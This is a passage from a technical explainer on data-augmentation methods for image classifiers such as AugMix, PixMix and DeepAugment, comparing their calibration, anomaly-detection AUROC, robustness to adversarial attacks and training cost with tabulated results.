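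Krumpl and colleagues measured calibration on clean ImageNet images using expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy without squaring them. The error was 3.6 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 2.4 for DeepAugment, 1.9 for AugMix and 1.5 for PixMix after 90 epochs. NoisyMix, which, like Mixup, trains on blended labels, scored 12.9, although it had the best accuracy on renditions of any single method.

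### Anomaly detection

A classifier must assign one of its labels even to an image that fits none of them. A network trained only on dog breeds will label a photograph of a house number as some breed of dog. Anomaly detection is meant to flag such images, for example when the classifier's confidence in its top label is low.

The usual measure of anomaly detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection 100%.

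Robustness could make anomaly detection harder. Augmentation teaches a network to give strange-looking images a familiar label, and AugMix's consistency loss penalises it for changing its prediction when an image is altered. This helps the network recognise a dog in fog, but an anomaly detector needs to react when an image, such as a house number, falls outside the training classes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier work in which several augmentations improved accuracy on corrupted images but made anomalies harder to detect.

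In their own ImageNet experiments, most augmentations improved anomaly detection. PixMix raised the AUROC from 79.7% to 85.7%, while Stylized ImageNet reached 84.8% and AugMix without its consistency loss reached 84.2%. Mixup lowered it to 72.2%, and images from EDSR, one of DeepAugment's two networks, lowered it to 71.7%.

However, the average hides large differences between kinds of anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to recognise scenes and measured its AUROC, in percent, on seven kinds of unfamiliar image:

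| Anomalies | Ordinary | PixMix |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 100.0 |
| Noise with only two pixel values | 47.7 | 100.0 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Kinds of scene not in the training set | 61.5 | 62.3 |

The three artificial kinds account for more than four fifths of the average improvement. PixMix gains less than a point on unfamiliar kinds of scene, which a scene classifier in use is more likely to be given than pure noise.

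#### A comparison of 56 models

Krumpl and colleagues ran the broadest test of how training affects anomaly detection. They applied 21 detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 models that had been trained on ImageNet in different ways. None of the models was trained specifically to detect anomalies. The eight test sets ranged from photographs of objects similar to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

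In this study, anomaly detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, although researchers have often assumed that more accurate classifiers detect anomalies better. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 among less accurate models, most of which had adversarial training, and slightly negative (−0.08) among more accurate ones.

These are the results for some of the models, in percent:

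| Training | Clean accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| DeepAugment | 76.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.9 | 88.6 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4 | 88.1 |
| PixMix, 180 epochs | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| Mixup | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |

(The first row is a model from a series of adversarially trained networks. Its attack size was zero, which amounts to ordinary training.)

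AugMix does slightly better than ordinary training and PixMix slightly worse, so PixMix's six-point gain does not reappear. The main reason may be that the two comparisons use different anomalies, though they also use different detectors. Mixup harms detection in both. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that strong regularisation of this kind narrows the range of a network's features and scores, so that ordinary images and anomalies overlap more.

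Anomaly detection also depends on how well the detector suits the model. This pairing explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the model or the detector did alone. Some of the best detectors, such as ReAct, rely on activation patterns typical of ordinary training and can do much worse on networks trained differently. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for models with unusual training. Adding AugMix or PixMix to an existing system is therefore a good reason to test its detector again.

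### Adversarial attacks

AugMix trains on random changes, whereas an attacker looks for the most harmful one. As a simplified example, suppose the score for the correct class depends equally strongly, with weight $g$, on each of an image's $n$ pixel values, and each value can move up or down by $\epsilon$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about $\epsilon g\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who picks every direction to lower the score reduces it by $\epsilon g n$, which is about 55 times as much for a CIFAR image with 3,072 values.

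AugMix makes larger and more structured changes to images than random pixel noise does, but it doesn't target the network's weak points. In the PixMix experiments on CIFAR-10, an attack that could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels produced an error rate of 91.3% with ordinary training, 86.8% with AugMix (without its consistency loss) and 82.1% with PixMix. On ImageNet, an attack with the same limit reduced the accuracy of every method tested to zero.

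Adversarial training is the standard defence, but in the AugMix paper it raised average error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.4% to 17.3%.

#### RobustAugMix

RobustAugMix tries to get both kinds of robustness by replacing one of AugMix's two augmented images with an adversarial one. If $g(x)$ is an AugMix version of the image $x$, and $\delta^*$ is the small change that most increases the loss, the network $f$ minimises

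$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x);\,f(g(x));\,f(x+\delta^*)\big).$$

The label still applies only to the clean image. The network learns to resist the attack by giving the adversarial image the same prediction as the other two.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. They also tried a variant, RTDA, which applies the label directly to the adversarial image by changing the first term to $\ell(f(x+\delta^*), y)$.

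RTDA was more robust than RobustAugMix on all three datasets. The gap was widest on ultrasound, where the strongest attack reduced RobustAugMix's accuracy to about 30% while RTDA's stayed above 70%. Training for agreement between predictions therefore seems a weaker defence than training on the attacked images with their labels. Ordinary adversarial training was more robust than RTDA on ultrasound, and it led by 3 to 5 points under strong attacks on X-rays. On mammograms, RTDA did better than adversarial training against all but the strongest attacks.

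The study also tested the networks on images with altered contrast. AugMix and RobustAugMix handled this better than RTDA on ultrasound, but the networks had trained on the same contrast changes, so this was not a test of an unfamiliar shift. The ultrasound dataset also consists of 3,119 frames from only 195 videos. If the researchers split it by frame, nearly identical pictures ended up in both the training and test sets.

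AugMix can also be added to adversarial training without changing the loss. When Yoo and Yoon did this on CIFAR-10, the error on corrupted images fell from 24.1% to 15.4%. The error fell from 69.2% to 62.9% under an attack that limits the total size of the change, but rose from 94.6% to 98.4% under one that limits the change to each pixel. The combination therefore improved robustness to corruptions more reliably than robustness to attacks.

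### Training cost

The methods spend their extra resources in different places. The table counts the work for each original training image in one epoch.

| Method | Images through the network | Simple image operations | Extra pictures to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | Crop and flip only | None |
| AugMix | 3 | 12 on average, at most 18 | None |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 1 | 6 on average, at most 9 | None |
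| PixMix | 1 | About 2 | About 19,000 |
| DeepAugment | 3 | None | About 2.4 million |

AugMix makes each augmented image from three chains of operations, averaging two operations per chain. Its consistency loss is computed from the original image and two augmented versions, which must all be in memory together, so a user with limited memory must use smaller batches or omit the loss.

DeepAugment treats its distorted images as separate training examples, so the memory per batch stays the same. The main added work is preparing and storing those images.

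Measured training times are scarce. The AugMix paper describes the method's overhead as limited, while the PixMix paper describes AugMix as potentially slow. Neither gives timings, but the number of images processed roughly indicates the amount of computation. The original AugMix network for ImageNet trained for 180 epochs with three versions of each image, so it processed six times as many images as a standard 90-epoch run. PixMix trains an existing network for 90 more epochs, which doubles the standard total if that network had the standard training.

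According to the AugMix paper, adversarial training takes about ten times as long as standard training. RobustAugMix is in the same range, because the medical study used seven steps to find each adversarial image, each a forward and backward pass through the network, before processing the three images in the loss.

AugMix, PixMix and DeepAugment require extra resources only for training. They leave the architecture unchanged, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.
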